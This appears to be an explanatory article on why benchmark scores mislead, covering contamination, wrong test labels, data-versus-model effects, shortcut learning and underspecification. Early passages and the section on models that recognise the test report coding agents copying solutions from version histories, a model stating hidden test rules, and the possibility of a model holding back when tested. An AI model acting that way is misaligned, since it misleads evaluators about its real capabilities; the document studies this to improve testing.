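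The same preprint also covers coding agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out programming tasks. Slight changes to 89 familiar tasks reduced the success rate of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%, and that of Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder.

Agents can also come across the answers during the test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes cases where an agent with web access retrieves the questions and answers while working. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis dropped one coding test from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. Keeping the test out of the training text does not prevent this, so testers have to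 read the agent's logs or cut off its access to the answers.

### Wrong answers in the test set

If the recorded answer to a test question is wrong, a model that gets the question right loses a point. Suppose a test has two possible answers, a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the model's own mistakes. A model with true accuracy *a* then has an expected score of

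*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

The second term covers cases where the model and the label are both wrong and so agree. With *a* at 95% and *e* at 3.3%, the score is about 92%. Label errors of this kind lower the score of any model that is right more than half the time, though the score may rise if the training labels contain the same errors. As models improve, errors in the test labels also cause a growing share of apparent failures. They cause about 39% of the failures in this example and would cause all of them for a perfect model.

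*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten widely used test sets and found that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and people checked them. Correcting the errors did not change the ranking of the models. More recent tests have harder tasks, and auditors have found much higher error rates in them.

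SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports from open-source projects. A model writes a fix, and automatic tests that it cannot see determine whether the fix counts as correct, so the tests serve as the label. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the task description did not specify. For example, one test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description did not mention, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions missing from the description. The remaining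 flawed tasks had various other problems.

The figure of 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, on which a model had done badly. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is still large compared with the six-point rise in the best published score, from 74.9% to 80.9%, over six months. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that neighbouring agents in the top ten differed by less than the errors in the tests.

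The audit also shows how faulty tests and contamination can interact. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not spell out, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Such a test lowers the scores of models that have seen only the task description and favors those that have seen the solution.

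OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. Its audit of the 731 public tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, used an automatic filter to flag 286 for closer review. AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the total). Software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%) in a separate review. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Another audit, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

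Some broken tasks can raise the score. In 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers judged the main problem to be tests that check too little, which lets incomplete fixes pass. The best models had reached 80.3% on the same 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 of those percentage points, so at least 10 came from broken ones. Weak tests, lucky guesses about what the hidden tests required and knowledge of the original solutions could all have helped models pass broken tasks.

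Expert review does not rule out errors either. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems, written and checked by mathematicians for the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, it published a new version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. As described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Errors in these answers should mostly lower scores, because a model is unlikely to give a specific wrong answer by chance.

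The difference between 5% and 42% suggests that a second reader can easily miss what the first one missed. It has been more productive to have people examine cases where strong models disagree with the recorded answer or fail repeatedly. This mainly finds errors that lower the score, so reviewers must also examine solutions that passed to find tests that are too lenient.

### Models that recognise the test

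A test score indicates how a model will perform on new cases only if the model treats them as it treats the test cases. If a model makes errors at one rate when it recognises a test and at another in ordinary use, adding more test cases reveals nothing about the second rate, just as adding more X-rays from a hospital with few children reveals little about a children's hospital. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software deliberately designed to detect an emissions test and reduce the exhaust gases while the test lasted.

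*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* measures one kind of recognition, in which a model recognises a particular benchmark. On 9 of 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for computer agents, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. Its predecessor did so on 1. An automatic judge made these counts, so they are approximate. The preprint also cites an earlier report in which researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, and the model kept following the old one. Recognition inflates the score in these cases, but a model that held back when it recognised a test would score too low. Testers can edit familiar tasks to detect the problem. They can also make a test look like ordinary work and compare the results with records of actual use.

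## Can the score tell whether the data or the model is at fault?

A single test score cannot show whether the data or the model is at fault, because it measures them together. The score depends on the training data, the learning method (the type of model and its training settings), the test data, and how well the training and test data match. A model trained on films from an old X-ray machine may score poorly on films from a new one, even if both sets of films are flawless.

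The score alone can't show whether the data or the model is at fault, because different faults can produce the same score. Suppose our hospital expected its pneumonia program to score 90% and it scores 80%. The radiologist may have mislabelled some training films, or the training set may contain too few children. The model may be too small, or the developers may have stopped training too early. The fault may also lie only in the test labels. The test films may come from a machine that is absent from the training data, or they may happen to be unusually hard.

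A score of 90% also has several possible explanations. The data and the method may both be sound. A robust method may have made up for careless labelling, because scattered errors partly cancel out when a model learns from thousands of films. Test cases may have leaked into the training data, or the training and test sets may share a shortcut or a labelling mistake. A bad score therefore shows that something is wrong but not where, and a good score is possible even when the training data are faulty.

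People who build training sets for language models have the same difficulty. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) points out that they use the same tests but different model designs, settings and amounts of computing. When a model trained on one dataset outscores a model trained on another, they can't tell whether the data or one of these other differences is responsible.

### Changing one thing at a time

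Developers can separate the two causes by changing one factor and holding the others fixed. Suppose the hospital has an old training set, A, and a new one, B, with the same films but labels that a second radiologist has corrected. The developers train two types of model on each set and test all four models on the same test set.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 80% | 84% |
| Dataset B | 88% | 89% |

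Switching from dataset A to dataset B adds 8 points with model 1 and 5 points with model 2, an average of 6.5 points. Switching from model 1 to model 2 adds 4 points on dataset A and 1 point on dataset B, an average of 2.5 points, so the labels were the bigger problem on this test.

The effect of changing the data depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction, so there is no single answer to how much of the improvement is due to the data. A team that had tried only A with model 1 and B with model 2 would see a rise of 9 points. If we change the data first, the data account for 8 of those points and the model for 1. If we change the model first, the model accounts for 4 and the data for 5. Averaging the two orders gives 6.5 points for the data and 2.5 for the model, which also add up to 9, but this is a compromise between the two orders.

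Some of these differences may be due to chance. If the four models failed on unrelated films, a test set of 2,000 films would give a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points on each average effect and about 3.1 points on the interaction, which is only 3 points. In practice the margins are usually smaller, because models tend to fail on the same films. But they don't include variation between training runs. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs with the same data and settings produce different models. Developers have to repeat each of the four runs to measure this variation.

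If all four scores had been close to 80%, neither change would have fixed the fault. The developers would then have to look for the cause in the test set, in a mismatch between the test set and the training data, or in faults that A and B share.

*Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* turns this kind of comparison into a procedure. Programs that predict which proteins interact had scored well in ordinary tests but did not generalise, and the researchers suspected biases in the training data. They first compare a program's original score with its score on an independent dataset to see whether there is a problem. To identify the cause, they change the data or the model to test one suspected cause, retrain, and check whether the score changes as expected if the suspicion is right.

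### Competitions in which only the data change

In an ordinary machine-learning competition, everybody gets the same data and the best model wins. The organisers of a data competition instead fix the model and the training recipe, and competitors submit training sets. DataComp did this for image-caption pairs, and DataComp-LM for language-model training text.

DataComp-LM's organisers provide a pool of web text with 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and competitors choose which text to keep. Standard software then trains a model on that text at one of five set scales, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and runs it on 53 tests. Li and colleagues ran 416 such experiments to provide a baseline and found that details of the filtering program could move a model's accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 35% to 44%. The model and training recipe were the same,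 so the nine-point difference came from the choice of text.

Two papers from 2026 apply the same design to AI systems that prepare data. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, an AI agent chooses examples for training a model that answers questions about images. The rules fix the pool of examples (665,298 in one case), the model, the computing budget and the tests, so the agent chooses only the subset. *DataPrep-Bench* covers language models that construct training data or judge its quality, and also measures their work by the performance of models trained on the resulting data.

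*Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (Shin, Buriek and colleagues, 2026) describes one competition entry in unusual detail. The competition, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, asked for data to improve Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Training on the entry's 1,000 examples raised the model's overall score on ten tests from 38.4% to 46.0%.

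Since the model and the recipe were fixed, the gain came entirely from the data, but it was not a general improvement. One test, LiveXivTQA, supplied almost half of the questions, and Shin and colleagues had picked their source of examples partly because it resembled that test. Accuracy on LiveXivTQA rose from 56.8% to 74.5%, which alone raised the overall score by 8.4 points. The other nine tests together lowered it by 0.8 points. The competition therefore mostly measured how well the training data matched the test data in this case.

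In later experiments Shin and colleagues compared random examples from the same source with filtered ones. They had Qwen answer each example 16 times and kept those that it got right at most 8 times. They then trained three other models on the examples chosen this way, which gives a real data-by-model table:

| Model | Random examples | Filtered examples | Data effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.5% | 49.1% | +1.6 |
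| Molmo-7B | 18.2% | 23.3% | +5.1 |
| Phi-4 | 31.4% | 32.7% | +1.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 31.6% | 30.7% | −0.9 |

Here the interaction between data and model is large enough to reverse the effect. Whether Phi-4 or Gemma3 scores higher also depends on which examples they learned from. But Shin and colleagues describe the runs with the other three models as robustness checks with few repetitions. Qwen's scores on random examples had a standard deviation of 1 point across runs. If the other models vary as much, only Molmo's gain is clearly larger than noise.

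For synthetic data, this comparison usually means training on synthetic cases and testing on real ones. A hospital that cannot share its patients' records might generate imitations, train one model on the imitations and another on the real records, and test both on real records that neither model has seen. The gap between the scores estimates what the imitations have lost for that task and that type of model. If the hospital tested on synthetic records instead, a model could score well by learning peculiarities of the generator. In a related experiment, Shin and colleagues replaced part of their training data with synthetic examples that a language model had rewritten into longer chains of reasoning. Models trained with larger shares of these examples did worse than those trained on the filtered data alone. Shin and colleagues tentatively attribute this to a mismatch in content or style,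 and do not conclude that synthetic data are harmful in general.

### Is a fixed recipe fair?

Holding the training recipe fixed means that only the data differ between runs, but the recipe may suit one dataset better than another. Shin and colleagues found that training on 10,000 random examples from their source did no better than training on 1,000 (46.7% against 47.5%). The extra examples may have had nothing to add, or the fixed recipe may have been unable to make use of them.

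In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on Li and colleagues' dataset and on a version from which they had removed duplicates more strictly. The original was better at one learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters, but the stricter version was better at a slightly higher rate. Both rates were values that practitioners commonly choose.

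Wang and colleagues conclude that each dataset deserves its own best settings. In their notation, the dataset to choose is the one with the lowest value of

min over *λ* of loss(*D*, *λ*),

where *λ* stands for the settings and the loss is measured on held-out text. In practice, a company's data team picks a dataset and another team then tunes the training to it, so this is closer to the decision that the company faces. It is also expensive, since it takes many runs per dataset. Their cheaper substitute is to train small models at a tiny learning rate. For 23 ways of preparing the data, the ranking from a model with 125 million parameters then had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from fully tuned models with 1 billion.

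Li and colleagues report experiments suggesting that gains from better data are largely independent of the training settings. Ten methods of preparing data also ranked in much the same order with their small models as with their 6.9-billion-parameter models. But Li and colleagues kept a fixed training recipe at every scale, while Wang and colleagues tuned the large models to each dataset, which is a harder test of a small-scale ranking. A nine-point difference under a fixed recipe probably reflects the data. To tell whether a one-point difference does too, the developers would have to repeat the comparison with other settings.

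The size of the model can matter too. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes on nine text collections with one recipe. The ranking of the collections was mostly stable across sizes, but MixtureVitae rose from near the bottom for the smallest models to the middle for the largest. At the largest size, it averaged 0.56 over 11 tests, against 0.57 for FineWeb-Edu, a well-known collection of educational web pages. It caught up almost entirely because of two tests that seem to reward practice with instructions and reasoning, which MixtureVitae contains a lot of. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu still led by 0.64 to 0.59. Depending on the tests chosen, an evaluator could therefore report either a near tie or a clear win for FineWeb-Edu from the same two models.

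### What is one training example worth?

The same logic extends from whole datasets to single cases. To find out what one film contributes, the developers can train the model with and without it and compare the scores:

value of film *i* = *S*(*D*, *M*, *T*) − *S*(*D* without *i*, *M*, *T*).

A film with a negative value makes the model worse and may have a wrong label. But if the archive holds two copies of a useful film, each copy gets a value of about zero, because the other is still there when one is removed. The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this. It is the average amount a film adds to the score across all the orders in which the developers could have added the films one by one. The 6.5 and 2.5 points in the two-by-two table are Shapley values for two changes.

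With 7,000 films, even the simple version takes 7,000 rounds of training, and there are far too many possible orders to try them all. Researchers therefore sample some of the orders or use approximations that avoid retraining. The effect of a single film is also usually smaller than chance variation between two training runs, so it is more practical to value groups of films, such as all those from one machine or one annotator.

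All these values depend on the test set. A film is "good" if it helps the model reproduce the test labels, whether or not those labels are right.

### When both sets contain the same mistake

Suppose the hospital's radiologists mistake scars from old infections for pneumonia, and they label both the training and the test data. Such scars appear on 5% of the films. Two models each classify 96% of the other films correctly. One has learned the radiologists' error and repeats it on every scarred film, while the other has avoided it, perhaps because its developers had the scarred training films relabelled elsewhere.

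| | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the mistake | 0.95 × 96% + 5% = 96.2% | 0.95 × 96% = 91.2% |
| Avoided the mistake | 0.95 × 96% = 91.2% | 0.95 × 96% + 5% = 96.2% |

The test puts the worse model 5 points ahead. In general, if a share *s* of the cases carries the mistake and a model repeats it on a share *q* of those, then for a yes-or-no question

measured accuracy − true accuracy = *s*(2*q* − 1).

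The score is too high if the model repeats the mistake more than half the time, and too low if it does so less often.

Holding factors fixed does not help here, because the test set contains the mistake. If dataset B were a copy of A with the scars correctly relabelled, the two-by-two table could show a data effect of −5 points, and the developers would go back to A. Valuing each film separately would tend to give the mislabelled scars positive values. Faults deliberately planted in the training data can also leave ordinary test results unchanged.

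Research on robustness to label errors gives little reassurance about the radiologists' mistake, which has a pattern that a model could learn and carry over to new cases. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (Schwabe, Becker and colleagues, 2024), a review of 62 studies of data quality, describes how researchers typically produce label errors by replacing correct labels with false ones at random, which leaves no such pattern to learn.

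To find a mistake in its labels, the hospital needs to check a sample of patients against a source unlikely to share the mistake, such as CT scans or laboratory tests. A second radiologist from the same department may well repeat the mistake, and high agreement between the two would then look like evidence of good labels.

### Checking the data directly

Developers can also examine a dataset before training the model they intend to use. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposes a way to find likely shortcuts among a dataset's recorded attributes, such as the hospital or the camera. An attribute is a risk if it helps predict the label and a model can detect it in the image.

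They call the first property utility and measure it by mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the label *Y* from knowing the attribute *A*:

utility = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*).

*H* is the entropy, which is 1 bit for an even yes-or-no question and 0 when the answer is certain. Suppose half of the films show pneumonia, and the mark from the portable machine is on 80% of those and on 20% of the healthy films. Before we check for the mark, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Once we know whether it is there, one diagnosis is 80% likely and the uncertainty falls to 0.72 bits, so the mark's utility is 0.28 bits. If the mark were equally common on both kinds of film, its utility would be zero.

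To measure detectability, Pavlak and colleagues train a neural network to predict the attribute from the image. But a network can predict an attribute well without detecting it in the image. They showed this by leaving a set of skin photographs unchanged and inventing a "yes" or "no" attribute for each, with "yes" more common for malignant lesions. Networks predicted the invented attribute much better than chance because they could recognise malignancy and guess from that. Pavlak and colleagues therefore measure how much the prediction reveals about the attribute among cases with the same diagnosis. For the invented attribute, this amount was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

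They also planted real traces, such as image compression, in the photographs and varied how strongly each trace was associated with malignancy. The method classified 32 of 36 combinations as visible. The four it missed all involved very light compression, which barely affected models trained on those images. To test the effect of the visible traces, the researchers reversed the association, so that every benign lesion had the trace and no malignant one did. With heavier compression, the models' AUROC fell below 0.5 if the trace had been informative enough in training. Among traces of equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to reduce performance more.

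Among the collection's natural attributes, the greatest concern was which of two sources a photograph came from, followed by skin type, rulers and ink markings from the clinic. The researchers left out age, sex and the lesion's position because these are medically relevant, which they had to judge themselves because the calculation does not measure it. G-AUDIT, a 2026 method from Johns Hopkins and the FDA, also ranks attributes by utility and detectability. Such a ranking identifies risks in the data, but finding out whether a given model relies on an attribute requires testing that model. The screening also covers only recorded attributes, so if nobody noted which films came from the portable machine, the mark would not be on the list.

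Test sets need similar checks. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to compare the distribution of each feature in the test set with that in the target population, and to look for associations that should not exist. For example, the type of slide scanner should not vary with patients' age, although diagnoses may.

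Broader catalogues list what else to examine. Schwabe and colleagues group aspects of medical training data quality under 15 headings, including human error, device error and class balance. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published a draft catalogue called QUAIDAL in July 2025. According to Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), it is meant to turn the AI Act's abstract requirements for training data into concrete building blocks, measures and methods. Heise online's *Data quality* counts ten quality criteria in it, such as representativeness and diversity, and 143 metrics and methods. Such catalogues make it harder to forget a check, but a hospital could confirm that its records are complete, its patients are representative and its radiologists agree, and still have every scar labelled as pneumonia.

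Data that people judge to be good doesn't always train the best model, either. Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of only limited use for picking out useful text for language models. That result concerns web pages, where it is unclear what "quality" should mean. But whether a patient had pneumonia is a question of fact, and an expert with better evidence can correct the label.

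## Why can a test score not show which features a model uses?

A test score cannot show which features a model uses, because models that use different features can get the same score and may even give the same output on every test case.

A score is an average, so it does not show which cases a model got wrong. Two pneumonia programs that are each right on 90% of the films may fail on the same films or on different ones. If the answers are yes or no, the programs disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so they could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of the films. Developers who keep the individual outputs can see these disagreements, but the scores do not show them.

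Even a program's individual outputs on a test set may not show which features it uses. Suppose two programs give the same output on every film the hospital could produce. They will then give the same outputs on any test set drawn from those films, whatever its size, and no calculation based on those outputs can tell the programs apart. But whether a program relies on a feature depends on what it would output if that feature changed and everything else stayed the same. If the hospital never produces a film with a cloudy patch in the lung and no mark from the portable machine, its test set cannot contain one, so the test cannot show what the program would do with such a film.

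Films that show the patch without the mark are often rare but not impossible. If one film in 10,000 is of this kind, a test set of 2,000 has an 82% chance of containing none. Even a program that got every such film wrong would lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy on average.

### Two features that are each right nine times in ten

Suppose half of the hospital's films show pneumonia. The intended feature is the cloudy patch, and the shortcut is the mark. A feature agrees with the label when it is present on a pneumonia film or absent from a healthy one. Each feature agrees with the label on 90% of films, and given the label, whether one agrees is independent of whether the other does. Model A uses only the patch, outputting "pneumonia" when it is present, and Model B uses only the mark in the same way.

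| Which features agree with the label | Share of films | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | right | right |
| Only the patch | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | right | wrong |
| Only the mark | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% | wrong | right |
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | wrong | wrong |

Both models score 90% and have an AUROC of 0.90, but they disagree on 18% of films, or about 360 in a test set of 2,000.

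How much they disagree depends on how closely the features go together. If both agree with the label on a share *q* of the films, the models disagree on

2 × (0.9 − *q*).

For *q* = 0.85 this is 10%. For *q* = 0.9 it is zero. The two features then always coincide, so models A and B make mistakes on the same films, and the second step of the argument applies in full.

Training does not favour the patch over the shortcut, even though the patch has a real connection with the disease. When the two features conflict, the label is equally likely to match either, so no model that has only these two features can exceed 90% accuracy. Most training algorithms also reward confident correct predictions. This favours a third model that uses both features, giving a high or low score when they agree and an intermediate score when they conflict. Its accuracy is still 90% if coin tosses decide the conflicting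 cases, but its AUROC is 0.97, higher than that of the model that uses the patch alone.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, used pictures of stars and moons to demonstrate the problem. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A model could sort them by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All three rules work on new pictures of the same kind, so a model's score on those pictures does not show which rule it uses. A simple neural network did well on that test. When the researchers broke the link between shape and location, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, so it had learned location. They note that a convolutional network would not have learned this rule, because its structure makes location hard to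 use.

### Why training favours shortcuts

A label gives the right answer but not the reason for it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates this with a model that learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The model gets only pictures and labels, so it can use the water in the background, which correlates with the label. The survey describes two sources of such correlations. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so even a perfectly random sample of photographs would show the correlation. Others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Taking more pictures in the same way would not remove either kind.

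This explains why a model can learn a shortcut, but not why it would learn one instead of an equally good intended feature. Geirhos and colleagues compare this tendency with the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, by which speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". What counts as little effort for a network depends on its structure, its training data, the loss function and the training procedure. With the most common loss function, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. The usual training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the parameters in many small steps and also tends towards simple functions.

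Later work separates two properties of a feature, its predictivity and its availability. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) defines predictivity as the share of examples in which the feature matches the label, so the patch and the mark both have a predictivity of 90%. Availability is how easily a model can extract and use the feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied the two properties separately and found that a network may rely on the less predictive feature because it is easier to use. The paper's mathematical analysis suggests that this bias is inevitable in a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type, but does not arise in a linear model, which adds up weighted features.

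In the most extreme demonstration, two features always coincide. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Shah and colleagues (2020) joined pairs of images so that a handwritten 0 always came with a car and a handwritten 1 always came with a truck. Either half was enough to get every label right. The trained networks depended entirely on the digits, and replacing the vehicle did not change their output. Larger networks and several methods meant to make networks more robust gave the same result. On an ordinary test set of such pairs, the networks would have scored nearly perfectly, and the score would not have shown that they ignored the vehicles.

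The preference for simple features depends partly on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) repeated the experiment with different activation functions, the formulas that each unit of a network applies to its input. Changing only this formula made the networks rely more on one half of the picture or the other. However, the effect weakened with long training, and the networks eventually relied mainly on the simple features.

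Networks can also rely on shortcuts that predict the label less well than the intended features do. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examined tasks in which an image's many high-frequency components, which describe fine texture, predict the label better than its low-frequency components, which describe broad variations in brightness. Networks still learned from a few low-frequency components. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of how networks learn. In that analysis, shortcuts predict labels less well than the intended features but have more influence on the trained network's output.

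These explanations are weak in one respect, because researchers have no agreed measure of availability. *Sometimes less is more* lists several candidates, such as how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate two classes by a feature, or how easily a linear classifier can read the feature from an untrained network. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points instead to variance. In a set of coloured digits, colour accounted for more of the differences between images than the digit did, and networks learned to use it early in training. Without a measure fixed in advance, the claim that a network learned the easiest feature may be almost circular, since the only evidence that the feature was easiest may be that the network learned it.

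Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a more precise account, which also covers the effect of more data. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The length of the description, apart from a part that is the same for all models, is

*L* + *N* × *D*,

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the model, *N* is the number of training cases, and *D* is the average number of extra bits per label that the model's imperfect predictions cost. With few cases, *L* dominates and the simplest model wins. A complex model overtakes it when

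*N* > (difference in *L*) / (difference in *D*).

In the 90% example, knowing one feature leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label, and knowing both leaves 0.26. A model that has learned the mark can therefore save 0.21 bits per film by also learning the patch. If describing the patch takes 1,000 bits, learning it is worthwhile from about 4,700 films. But dropping the mark is never worthwhile for this kind of accuracy, because the mark carries information about the label that the patch lacks. If the two features always coincide, a network that has learned the mark saves nothing by also learning the patch, however many films it is trained on.

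Marty and colleagues also conclude that, past a certain point, more data can make a model less robust, because it becomes worthwhile to learn complicated cues that reveal where a case came from. They tested the theory on coloured digits with small watermarks, where they could control how complex and how predictive each feature was, and report that networks switched features in the order the theory predicted. The same calculation has not yet been shown to work on real data, where nobody can list the features in advance or say how many bits each one takes.

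### Learning a shortcut without failing because of it

A model that has learned a shortcut does not always fail, even on data from elsewhere. Li (2026) proves this in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* for a setting like the 90% example. The setting has one intended feature and one shortcut, which are independent given the label, and the model is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The intended feature agrees with the label in a share *p* of cases, both in training and in later use. The shortcut agrees with the label in a share *s* of training cases and a share *t* of cases in later use.

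Suppose first that the intended feature is perfect (*p* is 100%). Training still gives the shortcut some weight if the shortcut agrees with the label more often than not. But the intended feature gets more weight and decides every case, so the model makes no mistakes anywhere. The shortcut affects only how confident the model is.

If the intended feature is imperfect, the model switches to the shortcut once *s* exceeds *p*. From then on the shortcut alone decides every case. Whether this does any harm depends on *t*, which the training data do not reveal. Compared with a model that uses the intended feature, the error rate changes by

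*p* − *t*.

Suppose the patch agrees with the label on 90% of films, and the mark agrees with the label on 95% of the training films. The model then follows the mark. At a hospital where the mark is just as reliable, the model is wrong on 5% of films, which is better than the 10% it would get wrong by following the patch. The same model is wrong on 30% of films at a hospital where the mark agrees with the label on 70%, and on 60% where the mark agrees on only 40%, which is worse than guessing at random.

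Li checked this with simulated data in which the intended feature agreed with the label in 77.5% of cases and the shortcut in 90%. The trained models did well on new data where the shortcut agreed with the label in 85% of cases, and badly where it agreed in 35%. More training data of the same kind makes a learner more likely to choose the shortcut over the intended feature. For a learner that picks whichever of the two features makes fewer mistakes on the training data, Li's formula gives a probability of at least 99% that it picks the shortcut with 600 training cases.

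The 90% example lies on the threshold because *s* and *p* are equal. Li's threshold depends only on which feature predicts better, as one would expect of a linear model. But according to the results on availability, a neural network may switch to a shortcut even when it predicts slightly less well than the intended feature. Li describes the model as deliberately minimal, so its use is to distinguish three claims: that training gives a shortcut some weight, that the shortcut decides the output, and that the model fails because of it. Each claim needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it.

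### Models that tie on the test and differ elsewhere

The training data alone does not determine which features a model uses. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that two models trained in the same way often have different faults. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data.

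A simple model of an epidemic shows how this can happen. In its early days, the number of infected people grows at a rate of

*β* − 1/*D*,

where *β* is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and *D* is the number of days for which that person is infectious. The early case numbers determine only this difference. With *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 10, the growth rate is 0.2 per day, and with *β* = 0.7 and *D* = 2 it is 0.2 as well. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well. But in the standard version of the model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that which forecast the fitting procedure produced depended on the value of *D* from which it started.

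They then looked for the same effect in large neural networks. They trained the same type of model many times on the same data, usually changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. After checking that the models scored equally on ordinary held-out data, they ran stress tests, which examine behaviour that the ordinary test does not measure. Some stress tests reported results separately for different groups of cases, some used data that differed from the training data in a chosen way, and some changed one part of an input and compared the outputs.

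In one experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They also took BiT, a larger model already trained on 300 million other images, and trained 30 copies of it further on ImageNet. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
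| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The evidence of underspecification is the variation in accuracy between copies of the same model. The fall in average accuracy shows only that the altered images are harder. Accuracy varied between copies of ResNet-50 more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images did not predict its score on pixelated ones. Even on ordinary images, where their scores were practically equal, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 16% of the images on average. On ObjectNet they differed on 51%. Copies of BiT, a larger model trained on more data, varied less than copies of ResNet-50 on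 pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast, so the larger model and extra data did not remove the problem.

In a study of language models, the researchers could link the differences to a particular shortcut. They trained 100 versions of BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then used sentences in which the wording settles the answer but a model could also guess from stereotypes about a profession, and measured how closely each version's guesses followed the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and a version's accuracy barely predicted its correlation.

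D'Amour and colleagues tested 15 versions of a model that predicted acute kidney injury from hospital patients' records. Doctors would want such a model to use signs of the patient's condition. The time of a blood test also helps to predict the injury, because staff take extra samples from patients they are worried about, but those habits differ between hospitals. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the versions did worse and their results differed more. These changes altered the decisions of two versions that differed only in the random seed, but mostly for different patients and times. A version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so the others had not needed that information to reach their scores.

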